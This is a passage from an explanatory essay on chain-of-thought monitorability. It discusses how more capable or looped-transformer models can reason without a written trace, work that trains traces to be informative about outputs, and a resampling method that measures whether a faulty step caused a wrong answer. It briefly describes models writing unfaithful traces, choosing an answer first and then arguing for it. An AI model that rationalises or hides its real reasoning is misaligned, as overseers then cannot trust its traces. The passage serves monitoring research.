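Part of the cause is that the underlying models are improving. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before reasoning training can also do more without a written trace. Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a post that collects evidence for this trend, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once. The extra passes before each token would let a model do more successive steps internally, so it would need to write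 fewer of them down.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still use its trace when it writes one. But the argument that a model *must* have used its written steps now applies only to harder or longer tasks. A slip in GPT-6 Astra's trace on an easy problem would therefore be weaker evidence about the cause of a wrong answer than the same slip by a model that had to write out steps to solve the problem.

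Training may be able to strengthen the link between trace and answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for traces that are informative about its output. They use mutual information, which for a trace C and an output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known. The method made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had become less informative, and in other models it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. Still, a trace can predict the output perfectly without being faithful, for example if the model chooses an answer first and then writes an argument for it.

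### From the place of an error to its cause

Locating an error in a trace requires only the text and a way to check it. To find out whether the error caused the wrong answer, researchers have to change it. They can restart the model many times from the faulty step, half of the time with the mistake corrected and half of the time with it left in place. The effect of the error is then

P(right answer | step corrected) − P(right answer | step unchanged).

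Suppose a model gives the right answer in 17 of 20 runs with the corrected step and in 5 of 20 with the original one. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the mistake was a major cause of the failure. If the model had been right in only 6 runs with the corrected step, the original step would be just as false, but correcting it would have made little or no difference.

The unchanged runs are needed because a model sometimes recovers by itself or succeeds on a second attempt. Without them, it is unclear how much of an improvement comes from the corrected value, as in Abdollahi and colleagues' test on code-execution traces.

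Even a large effect shows only that the answer depended on the written step, not why the model wrote a wrong number there. The model may have fetched the wrong item, or had the right value internally and failed to write it. Both mistakes can produce the same text, so telling them apart requires intervening on the model's activations, for example by switching off an attention head and checking whether the right number appears.
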